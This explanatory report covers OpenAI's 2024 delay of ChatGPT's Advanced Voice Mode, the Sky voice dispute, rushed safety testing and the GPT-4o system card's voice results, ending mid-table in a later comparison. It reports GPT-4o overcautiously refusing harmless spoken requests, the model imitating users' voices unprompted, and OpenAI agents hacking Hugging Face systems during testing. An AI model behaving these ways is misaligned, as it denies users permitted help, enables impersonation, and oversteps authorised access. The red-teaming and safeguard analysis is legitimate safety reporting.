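# OpenAI's June 2024 Delay of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode

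## What did OpenAI show and promise in May 2024?

On 25 June 2024 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, postponed the first limited release of Advanced Voice Mode by a month. The feature let people talk aloud with GPT-4o, an AI model that OpenAI had demonstrated on 13 May. Some paying subscribers had been due to get it in late June, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant, citing safety testing*, a reprint of a Washington Post story.

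### From three models to one

ChatGPT already had a Voice Mode, which OpenAI launched on 25 September 2023 in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak*. It used three separate models in sequence. Whisper, a speech recogniser, turned the user's words into text. A language model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, wrote an answer. A text-to-speech model then read the answer aloud in one of five voices, which OpenAI had made from recordings of hired actors. *Hello GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's announcement of 13 May 2024, put Voice Mode's average delay at 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4.

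It also lost most of what makes speech different from writing. Because only text passed from one model to the next, GPT-4 could not detect whether a person sounded amused or upset, tell several speakers apart or detect background sounds. It also could not laugh or sing in its replies.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o (the "o" is for "omni") as a single neural network on text, images and audio, and the same network took in the sound and produced the reply. It could respond in as little as 232 milliseconds and took 320 on average, which is close to the pause people leave in conversation and about a seventeenth of the delay with GPT-4. Mark Chen, who headed frontiers research at OpenAI and took part in the demonstration, stressed in an interview for Axios' *ChatGPT's new voice welcomes interruptions* (2024) that emotion was also no longer lost in processing.

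The live demonstration lasted about 15 minutes, before an audience of OpenAI employees. ChatGPT coped with people talking over it. It read a bedtime story with more and more drama, then in a mock robot voice, and it sang. When Chen asked for help with nerves and began to hyperventilate, it told him that he was not a vacuum cleaner. The joke depended on hearing his breathing, which a transcript would hardly have captured. As the presenters were wrapping up, ChatGPT made an unprompted remark about someone's outfit, which they ignored.

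A model that hears and speaks directly is harder to control than one that only writes. In the earlier system, GPT-4 received and produced only text, and a separate component supplied the voice, so safeguards built for text could cover the whole exchange. GPT-4o generates the sound itself, so the developer has to control the voice and tone as well as the words, and refusals learned for typed questions have to hold for spoken ones. OpenAI had already warned in 2023 that synthetic voices could help people impersonate public figures or commit fraud, and had therefore limited the older technology to chats in its actors' voices.

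Some of the risk exists even without a bad actor. Visar Berisha, who studies speech technology at Arizona State University, told NPR that voice can convey sincerity, urgency or joy, and so deepen a user's connection with the machine until it might become addictive (Michigan Public, *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice*, 2024).

### What OpenAI released and what it held back

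OpenAI acknowledged on 13 May that audio brought "a variety of novel risks" and left the details to a forthcoming system card, the document in which it reports a model's risks, tests and safeguards. It did commit to one limit: GPT-4o would speak only in preset voices. More than 70 outside experts, in fields such as social psychology and misinformation, had already tried to make the model misbehave, a practice known as red teaming. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told Axios that red teaming was not enough by itself and that OpenAI also had to widen access and see what "weird things" people did with the model.

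The model released to the public that day accepted text and images and answered in text. It was available to free users and to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, the paid tier, and developers could build on it in the same form. The release did not include speech input or output. OpenAI said it still had to work on technical infrastructure, safety, and usability over the following "weeks and months". It planned to improve usability through post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

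Besides that open-ended estimate, OpenAI promised that a new Voice Mode would reach Plus subscribers "in the coming weeks" as an alpha, a first release to a small group. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* repeated the promise. Neither post gave a date. The two timescales are compatible, since an alpha can come long before a full release, but readers could easily notice only the shorter one.

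Many users thought they already had the new voice. The app offered them GPT-4o and had a headphone button for voice conversations, but the button still started the old voice system, with GPT-4o now writing the text between the speech-to-text and text-to-speech steps. *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet* (Willison, 2024) explained the mix-up two days after the launch. Willison thought it entirely understandable, because most people do not distinguish a model from the features around it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Does anyone have access to the new voice model yet?*, one user described telling the app a joke and asking whether it could laugh, to which it said no. Willison noted that on 16 May OpenAI added a notice to its iPhone app saying that the new Voice Mode was still to come.

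### The Preparedness Framework

Before deploying a model, OpenAI also had to rate it under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks adopted in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The policy then tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which ranges from completing chains of tasks to surviving and replicating without human help. OpenAI rated a model in each category as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It could deploy only models rated medium or below after safeguards.

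GPT-4o passed with an overall rating of medium risk. On its scorecard of 8 May, five days before the announcement, OpenAI rated the model medium for persuasion and low for everything else, both with and without safeguards. The highest category sets the overall rating. Medium persuasion meant that GPT-4o could produce content about as convincing as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper.

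The rating allowed OpenAI to release voice, but it was only loosely related to whether voice was ready. In June, the company would say that the model was not yet good enough at refusing certain content. That problem falls mostly outside the four categories, because a voice assistant could say many things OpenAI forbids without coming close to causing a catastrophe.

OpenAI has since changed the policy. The Decoder described a revision with two capability levels, High and Critical, and tracked categories that include AI self-improvement. The old limit on deployment no longer applies. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical in cybersecurity and planned to release it with stronger safeguards.

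### The dispute over Sky

The voice in the May demonstration was Sky, one of ChatGPT's original five voices. Many listeners thought it sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who plays an AI assistant that a lonely man falls in love with in the 2013 film *Her*. Most of the dates for these events come from OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024).

OpenAI's casting directors issued a call for actors on 10 May 2023 and had more than 400 submissions within a week. They cut these to 14 before presenting their favourites, and an internal OpenAI team picked the final five, who recorded in San Francisco in June and July. On 11 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice, but she declined a week later. Sky and the other four voices went live on 25 September. A Washington Post article of the time, which The Philadelphia Inquirer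 (2024) later quoted, already compared Sky with Johansson's character.

Altman tried again on 10 May 2024, asking Johansson's team whether she might reconsider and join as a future additional voice. OpenAI gave the demonstration three days later, and Altman posted the word "her" on X the same day.

OpenAI began talking to Johansson's team on 15 May and paused Sky on 19 May. The next day, Johansson said in a public statement that Altman had told her that her voice would be "comforting to people", and that she had refused for personal reasons. She said the demonstration had left her "shocked, angered and in disbelief", because even close friends could not tell the difference. She took Altman's post as a hint that the resemblance was intentional. She also said that OpenAI withdrew Sky reluctantly, after her lawyers wrote two letters asking exactly how it had made the voice.

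Altman replied that Sky was not Johansson's voice and that OpenAI had never intended a resemblance. He said the company had cast Sky's voice actress before approaching Johansson and had paused the voice out of respect for Johansson. Axios' *Scarlett Johansson says lawyers got OpenAI to shut down "Her" voice* (2024) reported that he also apologised for not communicating better.

The evidence on the casting favours OpenAI. The Washington Post reviewed documents and recordings and interviewed people involved for a report that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*. It found that OpenAI had hired a different actress months before Altman first contacted Johansson. In brief recordings of her first voice test, the actress's natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Her agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film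 to the actress. Some of this evidence comes from interested parties, and OpenAI itself supplied the documents, but the recordings are hard to dismiss.

Acoustic comparisons also suggest that Sky was not Johansson's voice, though the two were similar. At NPR's request, Berisha's laboratory compared Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses and found that Johansson sounded more like Sky than 98% of them did. But the software often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as even closer, according to Michigan Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). Berisha concluded that the two voices were similar but probably not identical. DeepMedia, a deepfake-detection company, found no match and thought cloning "very unlikely", though its chief executive, Rijul Gupta, added in IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between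 Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024) that only OpenAI knows what it trained on.

None of this settles whether anyone at OpenAI wanted a voice like the one in *Her*, or was pleased by the resemblance. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour, told the Post that Murati alone made the casting decisions and that Altman was travelling for much of the process. Murati told NPR that she had to go and listen to Johansson's voice after people drew the comparison. But Altman had called *Her* his favourite film about AI, had approached Johansson, its star, twice, and posted the film's title on X on launch day. Michigan Public reported that it was still unknown whether he had ever privately suggested Johansson as an inspiration to the casting team. His post is much better evidence that he welcomed a resemblance than that he planned one.

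The distinction could have mattered in court. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, thought Johansson might have a strong case and pointed to the singer Bette Midler's 1980s win against Ford, which had hired an impersonator to replace her in advertisements. Midler's case differed in that Ford sought an impersonator after she refused, whereas OpenAI had recorded Sky before it asked Johansson. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that a jury would probably have to decide whether listeners could identify the voice as Johansson's, and that Altman's post and his approaches to her would count against OpenAI.

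Sky was still missing when OpenAI announced the delay in June, and the company did not say whether the voice would return (9to5Google, 2024).

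## Why was the voice alpha postponed, and when did users get it?

OpenAI announced the delay on 25 June 2024 in a post on X, which VentureBeat (2024) reprinted in full. The company said it needed "one more month to reach our bar to launch". It said the remaining work included improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", working on the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people without slowing the real-time responses.

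OpenAI had named these same three kinds of work on 13 May. Six weeks later all three were still unfinished, and OpenAI gave little indication in the post of how much progress it had made on any of them.

"Certain content" could mean almost anything OpenAI's policies forbid a model to produce, and the Indianapolis Business Journal noted that the company disclosed no specifics. OpenAI also named no test the feature had to pass before launch and no failure rate it would accept. A month later, nobody outside the company could check whether Advanced Voice Mode had met OpenAI's standard or only that a month had passed.

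In the same post, OpenAI said it would start small, gather feedback and expand based on what it learned, an approach it calls iterative deployment. It planned to give all Plus users access in the fall, but the exact timing depended on meeting its "high safety and reliability bar". It was working separately on video and screen sharing, which let ChatGPT see through a phone's camera or view the phone's screen, but it gave no date for these features.

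Some press coverage oversimplified the reasons. The Indianapolis Business Journal's story opened with a need for more safety testing, though OpenAI's post did not mention testing. SCMP's *OpenAI delays advanced voice feature for ChatGPT*, which carried a Bloomberg report, mentioned only safety in its subheading. In the report itself, Bloomberg also wrote that OpenAI wanted the capacity to handle requests from millions of users safely and effectively.

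### Safety and computing capacity

Safety is the best-supported explanation for the delay, though much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. In July 2024, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Washington Post that the company had withheld some multimedia features "initially to continue our safety work" (the Sun Journal reprinted the story). Held did not name voice, but speech was the most obvious feature missing from the May release. She presented the decision as part of keeping the voluntary promises on safety testing that OpenAI had made to the White House in 2023.

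When OpenAI opened the alpha on 30 July, it said it had added guardrails against requests for violent or copyrighted content. The phrase "certain content", used five weeks earlier, probably referred partly to this material, although OpenAI did not explicitly make the connection. It may also have referred to erotic content and the unauthorised cloning of voices, which the system card of 8 August also covered, according to Candid.Technology's *GPT-4o is ‘unlikely’ to cause catastrophe; gets ‘medium’ risk score*.

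By 28 June, in the same week as the statement, OpenAI had mistakenly given a small group of users access to the voice. *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* (Willison, 2024) shares one user's video of the model telling a spooky story in a very realistic voice, with thunder in the background. Willison thought the video was probably genuine because OpenAI had confirmed the mistake to the technology site Tom's Guide. The accident showed that the voice itself already worked, so OpenAI was not waiting for that. The thunder also suggests why audio is harder to police than text, since a filter that reads only a transcript would miss any sound that is not a word.

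OpenAI had an incentive to stress safety that summer. Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In June, several current and former employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let their workers warn the public about risks. VentureBeat wrote in its report on the alpha that the slow rollout seemed designed to answer such criticism. Although this is a guess about OpenAI's motive, and the model may also have had real faults, it is a reason not to rely on the company's word alone.

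Computing capacity is a weaker explanation for the alpha's delay. A small test group does not need infrastructure for millions, so this part of the statement explains the wait until the fall much better than it explains the extra month. Capacity does seem to have been tight, however. Velasco, in *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Anticipated Natural Voice Upgrade For ChatGPT*, reported that early users had a daily limit of unstated length and got a warning when three minutes remained. The daily limit was still there in October, with the warning now at 15 minutes.

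Altman discussed the shortage in a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 October 2024, saying the company faced hard decisions about how to divide its computing power among projects. Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says lack of compute capacity delaying company’s products* (2024), a repost of a TechCrunch article, linked the shortage to Advanced Voice Mode still lacking video. But the reporter, rather than Altman, may have made that link. In the CNBC account, republished by NBC Los Angeles as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while* (2024), Altman mentioned computing power when discussing future models. About video, he said only that it had no planned release date. Even if the link is right, it concerns video in October and is little help in explaining the delay of speech in June.

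### The Sky dispute and the rushed launch

There is no good evidence that the dispute with Scarlett Johansson over the Sky voice caused the delay. In its report on the alpha, VentureBeat described the delay as "following" the dispute, which is the correct order, but cited nobody who said the dispute caused it.

The dispute with Johansson may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI had withdrawn Sky only five weeks before it announced the delay, and the threat of a lawsuit could have made it more careful about imitation. One of the safeguards it described in July blocks speech in any voice other than the preset ones, but this does not show that the dispute changed its plans, because OpenAI had already promised to restrict GPT-4o to preset voices on 13 May, a week before Johansson's public statement. The clearest sign of the dispute is that the alpha had four voices, while the older Voice Mode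 had launched with five.

OpenAI's own posts in May clearly indicate that the company demonstrated the voice before it had a product to release. Its reasons for demonstrating it then are disputed.

*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), published in Fortune, draws on anonymous interviews with current and former employees and others who knew the company. According to these sources, OpenAI chose to launch GPT-4o on 13 May to take attention away from Google, which was due to open its I/O developer conference the next day. OpenAI's leaders expected Google to tease a model with similar abilities. The 13 May launch date left nine days for the safety assessments, and one source said that staff worked more than 20 hours a day to finish.

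Safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed releases for such teams despite objections from commercial staff, but this time she said the date could not move. OpenAI had not fully completed or verified the testing by launch day, though the safety team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe to launch.

OpenAI denied this account. It told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates, and that it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process" for GPT-4o.

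The Washington Post's July story supports the claim that the testing was hurried, partly with an account from inside OpenAI. A member of the company's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that the tests for catastrophic risks took place in a single week. This person thought that was enough time to complete them, but called the schedule "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. The team had prepared for the short schedule by doing practice runs and booking human evaluators in several cities. In April, it also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

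Three other people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed up. One complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners". She acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

The sources may differ between nine days and one week because they were counting different tests. The schedule was almost certainly tight, since OpenAI's own representative said so. The claim that OpenAI chose the date because of Google's conference is based on anonymous sources and the timing, and OpenAI rejects it.

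Both reports make the later delay easier to understand, though neither is about the voice alpha. The tests came before a release that accepted text and images but could not speak. OpenAI was still finishing its safety work on that text version in May, so it probably had little time for the voice, which brought extra risks. If the date of the demonstration depended on a rival's conference, it was also a poor guide to when the voice would be ready.

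The TechCrunch article claimed more than this evidence supports. It called the voice delay telling and cited Fortune as reporting that many people at OpenAI had not thought GPT-4o was ready to be shown. But Kahn and colleagues reported that opinion about o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024.

### A decision the Preparedness Framework did not require

GPT-4o's medium rating under the Preparedness Framework already allowed its release, so the framework did not prevent a June alpha. The rating partly accounted for speech, because OpenAI tested the model's persuasiveness in both audio and text.

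The delay was therefore a discretionary product decision, based on a standard that OpenAI had set but not published. OpenAI could have released the alpha in June without breaking the policy, or lowered the standard in July without telling anyone.

When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026, by contrast, outsiders could see which threshold was at issue and what OpenAI was doing about it. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and it slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also cited a security incident in which its agents hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and described a two-week pause in some training.

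### The rollout from July to December

OpenAI roughly kept to its revised date, opening the alpha on 30 July, 35 days after the statement and 11 weeks after the demonstration. Selected users received an email and a message in the app, but VentureBeat could not establish how OpenAI had chosen them.

The announcement was more specific about safety than the June statement. OpenAI said that more than 100 external red teamers had tested the voice in 45 languages. It had trained GPT-4o to speak only in the four preset voices, and had built separate systems to block the output if it still produced any other voice. OpenAI published the system card describing the tests nine days later, after the first users had already gained access.

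The alpha also lacked some features shown in May. ChatGPT could not see anything during a conversation, whereas in the demonstration it had used a phone's camera to help with a maths problem on paper. It also could not sing freely. In October, OpenAI was still working on loosening its restrictions on music and singing, according to *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen*, a summary posted on the company's forum. Velasco listed some ordinary ChatGPT features that did not work with the new voice, including memory of earlier chats and custom instructions (a user's standing preferences).

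| Step | OpenAI's target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental access | None | A small group had it by 28 June 2024 |
| Alpha for some Plus users | Late June, then late July | 30 July |
| System card | No date | 8 August |
| Access for all Plus users | Fall | From 24 September; 22 October in the EU |
| Video and screen sharing | No date | From 12 December in most countries |

The wider release also kept to the June schedule. On 24 September, OpenAI began giving access to all Plus users and to subscribers of Team, its plan for small groups, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*. It also added memory, custom instructions and five new voices, for a total of nine. In its post, which Thurrott (2024) reproduced, OpenAI joked that the voice could say "Sorry I'm late" in over 50 languages. Within two days, Altman announced that the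 rollout was complete, but many of the features from the demonstration were still missing, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024).

The September release did not reach all Plus users, as it left out the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. On 22 October OpenAI extended access to all of these except the United Kingdom, which its announcement, quoted in Neowin's *ChatGPT's Advanced Voice mode finally arrives in the EU* (2024), did not mention.

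OpenAI began releasing video and screen sharing on 12 December, seven months after the demonstration. Team subscribers, Plus users in most countries and users of the more expensive Pro plan were among the first to get them. Business and education customers had to wait until January. According to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT now can see what you see* (2024), OpenAI had no date for the EU, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein, but said it hoped to bring the features there soon.

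## What did the GPT-4o system card find about voice?

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, is the fullest account of the safety work behind the new voice. It also covers text and images but concentrates on speech. It describes the risks that speech adds, the safeguards against them and, for some of them, test scores. All the voice scores come from OpenAI's own tests.

### How OpenAI tested the voice

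The more than 100 outside red teamers whom OpenAI mentioned when it opened the alpha had backgrounds in 29 countries and tried out the model from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI divided the work into four phases:

- Ten people tested early versions of the model, with one request and one reply at a time.
- Thirty people tested versions that had the first safeguards and also accepted images. Some of these tests were longer conversations.
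- Sixty-five people tested more advanced versions, including candidates for release, with improved safeguards.
- Sixty-five people tested the final candidates in real time, using Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app. Earlier testers had used an internal tool.

The numbers add up to 170, so some people probably took part in more than one phase. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a company white paper by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), explains the trade-off behind testing in phases. An early version shows developers which risks they need to deal with, but not how safe the released product will be.

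The testers finished their work on the app at about the time OpenAI announced the delay, before most of the extra month began. OpenAI may have spent July fixing faults they found in the final phase, but it did not report when each fault was found.

Red teaming finds faults but does not measure how common they are, so OpenAI turned some of the testers' findings into scored tests and reused its existing written tests. For the written tests, OpenAI had Voice Engine, its text-to-speech (TTS) model, read the questions aloud to GPT-4o, then scored the words of GPT-4o's answers.

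This gave OpenAI many more tests than it could easily have recorded with people, but the company acknowledged several gaps. Some questions do not work when read aloud, such as an algebra problem full of symbols, and the TTS model might cause a wrong answer. Synthetic speech also lacks much of what happens in real conversations, including varied intonation, background noise and people talking over each other. Transcripts of the model's output do not record sound effects or a change of voice, so OpenAI examined the audio itself when it tested for voice imitation. OpenAI has since added tests that start from real users' recordings, according to its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the models that replaced Advanced Voice Mode.

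### Imitating the user's voice

GPT-4o sometimes started speaking in the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues cite this as a new risk that red teaming uncovered. In a recording that OpenAI published with the system card, the model shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's.

OpenAI called such cases rare. It linked some of them to short, often inaudible messages from the user, which can result from a cough or background noise in a car. It also noted that spoken conversations have more turns than written ones, and that those turns are more often cut short or garbled. The way GPT-4o generates speech may help explain the fault, though OpenAI did not offer this explanation. The model produces its output piece by piece, with each piece continuing what came before, including the user's speech. If the user's turn is broken off, the model may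 continue it instead of answering it.

People could use the same ability for the impersonation and fraud that OpenAI had warned about in 2023, for example if they could upload a recording of someone and ask for a speech in that person's voice. In *8th August 2024*, Willison (2024) concluded from OpenAI's precautions that the underlying model could produce almost any voice.

OpenAI had announced its two safeguards when it opened the alpha. In post-training, it gave GPT-4o examples of ideal replies in the preset voices so that the model would keep to them. It also built an output classifier, a separate model that checks the voice while GPT-4o is speaking and cuts off the conversation if it does not match the chosen one.

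OpenAI reported that the classifier caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the assigned voice in its internal tests. The tests included clips of other preset voices, clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human voices. OpenAI did not say how large a deviation had to be to count as meaningful.

The GPT-4o system card also reports the classifier's precision, the share of cut-offs that were justified, and its recall, the share of real voice changes that it caught. In the English test, precision was 0.96, so about four in every 100 cut-offs were false alarms. Recall was 1.0, so the classifier missed no voice changes, at least within rounding.

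The share of false alarms could be much higher in ordinary use, because precision depends on how common deviations are. If half the test conversations contained a deviation, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly cut off about 4% of the normal ones. If only 10 in 10,000 real conversations contained a deviation, a classifier with perfect recall and that same error rate would catch all 10 but also interrupt roughly 400 normal ones. OpenAI did not publish the mix of conversations in its test, so the true number of interruptions could be far lower.

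In other languages, precision was slightly lower, at 0.95, and recall was again 1.0. OpenAI warned that conversations outside English might be cut off more often than necessary and said it was working on this. It tested a sample of roughly the 20 most widely spoken languages and noted that performance would vary between them.

### Identifying speakers and guessing their traits

A model that processes speech could also identify speakers by their voices, which would threaten privacy and could make surveillance easier. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify anyone by voice, but the model could still name the author of a famous quotation. It should attribute "four score and seven years ago" to Abraham Lincoln when a stranger recites it, but it should not name a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence.

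OpenAI compared an early version of the model with the one it deployed. The share of speaker-identification requests that the model correctly refused rose from 83% to 98%. The share of acceptable requests that it answered rose from 70% to 83%, so the deployed version still refused about one in six. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, later found similar overcaution in a version for developers, which sometimes refused even to count the speakers in a recording.

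OpenAI also distinguished between two kinds of guesses about a speaker. GPT-4o was supposed to refuse to guess traits that cannot be determined from sound alone, such as intelligence, religion or criminal history. For traits that can plausibly be heard, such as accent or nationality, it was supposed to give a cautious answer, for example that the speaker sounds British.

The share of correct responses rose from 0.60 to 0.84, a large improvement, but the deployed model still got about one case in six wrong. The score also combines different kinds of mistakes, and OpenAI did not report how many there were of each. Guessing at someone's intelligence, for example, does more harm than refusing to discuss an accent.

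The card doesn't show whether these gains came from the month that OpenAI added in June. OpenAI called the two versions "GPT-4o-early" and "GPT-4o-deployed" but never dated the early one. Red teamers had been working with versions of the model since early March, so much of the improvement could have come before 25 June. OpenAI didn't publish scores for the version it had ready in late June, which would be needed to measure what the extra month achieved. It also gave no early scores for voice imitation or disallowed content.

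### Disallowed content

GPT-4o had already learned to refuse text requests for disallowed content, such as instructions for a crime, and OpenAI found that these refusals carried over well to speech. As a second safeguard, OpenAI ran its existing moderation model on transcripts of the user's and GPT-4o's speech, and blocked the output in certain severe categories.

OpenAI published two different sets of refusal results. In the PDF, the main table gives lower scores than the appendix, but on OpenAI's website the main table uses the appendix's figures.

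| Published figures | Safe responses: text | Safe responses: audio | Harmless requests not refused: text | Harmless requests not refused: audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main table in the PDF | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Appendix, and main table on the website | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

A score of 0.93 means that about seven in 100 spoken responses were unsafe, while 1.0 means almost none were. OpenAI did not explain the difference between the scores in either version, and it left the lower figures in the main table of a copy it posted that October. The two sets of scores may come from different versions of the model or of the test. The website suggests that OpenAI preferred the higher scores, but it could have forgotten to update the PDF.

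Both sets support OpenAI's narrower claim that the model was about as safe in speech as in text. They also show that the model refused between 9% and 18% of harmless spoken requests. The appendix gives separate safety scores for six severe categories, including self-harm instructions and extremist propaganda. The lowest audio score was 0.98, for sexual content involving minors.

OpenAI did not say when it made this finding. If refusals already carried over this well in June, the "certain content" it still had to work on was more likely specific to sound. But the good scores could equally have resulted from the work it did after June.

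OpenAI was also concerned about erotic and violent speech, which it thought could be more evocative or harmful than the same words in writing. Its moderation model checked a transcript of what the user said and blocked the output if the user had asked for such content. OpenAI gave no score for this safeguard and acknowledged in a footnote that it had not designed the safeguard for sounds without words, such as moans, screams or gunshots. It had "some evidence" that GPT-4o generally refused to make sound effects, but the thunder in the story from the accidental June release suggests that the model did not refuse reliably at that point.

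OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted material. It also adapted some of its text filters to spoken conversations and built new ones to block any output containing music. For the alpha, it told the model not to sing at all. Willison was sad about the ban, which he thought was meant to stop the model from reproducing recordings in its training data. OpenAI published no results for these filters but said it would track how well they worked.

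### Accents

Speech systems can work less well for people with some accents, so OpenAI used a wide range of voices in post-training. It then used Voice Engine to generate questions in three of its official voices and in 27 voices from speakers in many countries, and compared GPT-4o's performance on the two sets.

On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the more varied voices, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also found no difference in what the model refused. The results are encouraging, but all the speech was synthetic and in English. Red teamers also noticed that the model sometimes spoke languages other than English with a foreign accent.

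### Persuasion

OpenAI concluded that voice did not meaningfully increase the catastrophic risks covered by its Preparedness Framework. Persuasion was the only category it tested in speech as well as text.

For text, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it beat the human writers in three of 12 comparisons, which was just enough for a medium risk rating.

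The voice study involved more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not competitive. They listened to a recorded clip or had a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human doing the talking. OpenAI then measured the effect on their preferences between parties in a hypothetical choice, and measured it again a week later. OpenAI published these effects:

| What participants heard | Immediate effect | Effect a week later |
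|---|---|---|
| AI audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |
| AI conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Human conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |

The AI clips were 78% as effective as the human clips, and the AI conversations were 65% as effective as the human ones. For both, most of the effect was gone a week later. The negative figure means opinion had moved slightly in the opposite direction, though an effect this close to zero may be noise. After the second survey, OpenAI played participants clips supporting the opposing view to limit any lasting influence.

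OpenAI rated voice as low risk using thresholds it had set in advance. The study is good evidence that a single session with GPT-4o was less persuasive than one with a human. It does not show that GPT-4o was less persuasive in speech than in writing, because OpenAI changed the method between the two studies. It also provides little evidence about people who talk to the model every day. Red teamers had worried that false claims would be more convincing if the model spoke them with emotion, but OpenAI did not report whether the voices in the study did so.

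OpenAI staff also disagreed about the medium rating. After the May launch, a safety researcher told others there that GPT-4o might be a "high" risk for persuasion, which would have ruled out its release, according to a source who spoke to Kahn and colleagues. OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk.

OpenAI confirmed in its reply that some tests produced higher ratings, so the dispute is about whether those tests were valid. Kahn and colleagues did not report what the flaw was, which makes the company's explanation hard to assess. OpenAI also said that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. This is weak evidence on persuasion, since people misled by a chatbot may never realise it. It is also unclear whether the researcher's concern involved speech. According to OpenAI's *Updating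 our Preparedness Framework*, the company has since moved persuasion out of the framework and now relies on other measures, such as limits on political campaigning.

### Noise, interruptions and emotional attachment

OpenAI admitted that some of its safeguards were still at an early stage. It reported anecdotal evidence, without figures, that the model's safety behavior became less reliable with poor audio, background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted the model, even by accident. This is probably the most important limitation of the refusal scores, because OpenAI measured them with clean synthetic speech, while people use phones in kitchens, cars and busy streets. The ability to interrupt the model was also one of the new feature's selling points.

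Red teamers also got the model to repeat false information aloud and to make up conspiracy theories. GPT models already had this weakness in text.

The card's other warning was about emotional reliance, or unhealthy attachment to an AI system. During early testing, OpenAI saw people use language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that some red teamers told the model "I'll miss you" when the testing ended and thanked it more often than before.

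Such remarks may just be polite or joking, and OpenAI thought they appeared harmless, but it saw reasons to study them over a longer period. A humanlike voice could lead people to trust the model too much, including when it was wrong. Talking to the model might comfort lonely people, but it might also reduce their need for human company and affect healthy relationships. OpenAI also wondered whether people would get used to interrupting, since the model always lets them.

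OpenAI expected the risk of dependence to grow if the model could also remember personal details and carry out tasks, yet it added memory to the new voice mode in September. The system card contains no test score or specific safeguard for emotional reliance, only a commitment to further research. The testers' reactions led OpenAI to begin its first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being. It carried out the study with MIT researchers that fall, after releasing the voice mode to the public.

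## How have the voice safeguards held up since release?

OpenAI published the most direct evidence on 8 July 2026, when it began replacing Advanced Voice Mode with two new models, GPT-Live-1 for paying users and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini for free users. The GPT-Live system card reports tests of both against the models behind Advanced Voice Mode. The older models did worse in most categories, often by a wide margin.

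### Advanced Voice Mode against GPT-Live

OpenAI ran two tests. The first started from recordings of real users who had agreed to share their voice conversations. OpenAI removed personal details, transcribed each recording, generated the model's reply and judged whether the reply was safe. For the second test, it generated written prompts from its own safety policies, aiming at rare and difficult cases, and turned them into speech. These are the scores for the two full-size models, where 1.00 would mean that every reply was safe:

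| Category | Real audio: Advanced Voice Mode | Real audio: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
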